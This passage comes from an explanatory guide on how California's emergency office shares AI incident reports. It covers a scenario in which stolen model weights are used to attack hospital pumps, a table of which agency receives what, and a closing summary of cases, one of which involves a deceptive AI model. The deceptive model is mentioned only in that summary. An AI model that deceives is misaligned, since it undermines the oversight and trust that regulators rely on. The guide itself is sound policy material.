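- **National security:** a foreign government may have the weights, so the official should use encrypted channels and ask the FBI whether to involve the NSA's center.

Because an employee may have stolen the weights, the official asks the FBI before calling the developer.

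The FBI can look for the thief and the attacker. At the same time, CISA can help the hospital and warn others, and the FDA can deal with the pumps, which are medical devices. Each agency gets its own version of the report.

| Recipient | What it receives | What Cal OES removes |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | The full account of the theft and the attack, including the developer's access records and the names of staff who could reach the weights | Details of how the developer trains its models |
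| CISA | How the attacker entered the hospital's network, the pump flaw and the internet addresses the attacker used | The names of the developer's staff, its access records and its storage arrangements |
| FDA | The make and version of the pumps, the flaw and the number and type of injuries | Everything about the theft, the developer's security and the attacker's internet addresses |

Cal OES should remove patients' names from all three versions. The FBI can get them from the hospital if it needs them.

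The protections also differ. Cal OES marks the FBI's copy as provided in confidence. Because an attack on a hospital's network concerns critical infrastructure, it sends CISA's version to the PCII office and completes the paperwork afterwards. The official also calls CISA's state coordinator so that the agency's responders know the PCII office has the report. For the FDA's version, Cal OES asks for a confidentiality undertaking and marks any commercial information.

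Cal OES should send the FDA its copy directly. The copy would have stronger protection if CISA passed it on under the PCII program, but that would take longer, and this version doesn't contain the developer's most sensitive information.

By 5 p.m. the official has called and emailed the FBI's Sacramento field office, CISA and the FDA's emergency staff. Cal OES does not wait for the undertakings, because patients are in danger. Each email names the other two agencies and asks all three to agree on a warning that evening. The FBI may want to watch the attacker for longer, but the official should tell it about the danger to patients at other hospitals. At 6 p.m. the official calls again anyone who has not confirmed receipt.

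Cal OES cannot send the report to those hospitals or to the pump manufacturer if they are private. It can ask CISA and the FDA to warn them in the agencies' own words. If New York's copy arrives later that week, the New York office should compare it with what the FBI has and send it only if it adds new information.

### The step that decided each case

The deciding factor was different in each case. In the Hugging Face case, it was the definition of a critical safety incident, which probably left Cal OES without a compulsory report to send. In the deceptive model case, it was the reporting deadline, because New York could receive a report up to 12 days before California did. For the internal-use summary, it was the wording of each state's sharing clause. In the hospital case, Cal OES clearly had the power to share, and the decisive step was choosing three recipients and deciding what each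 needed to see.
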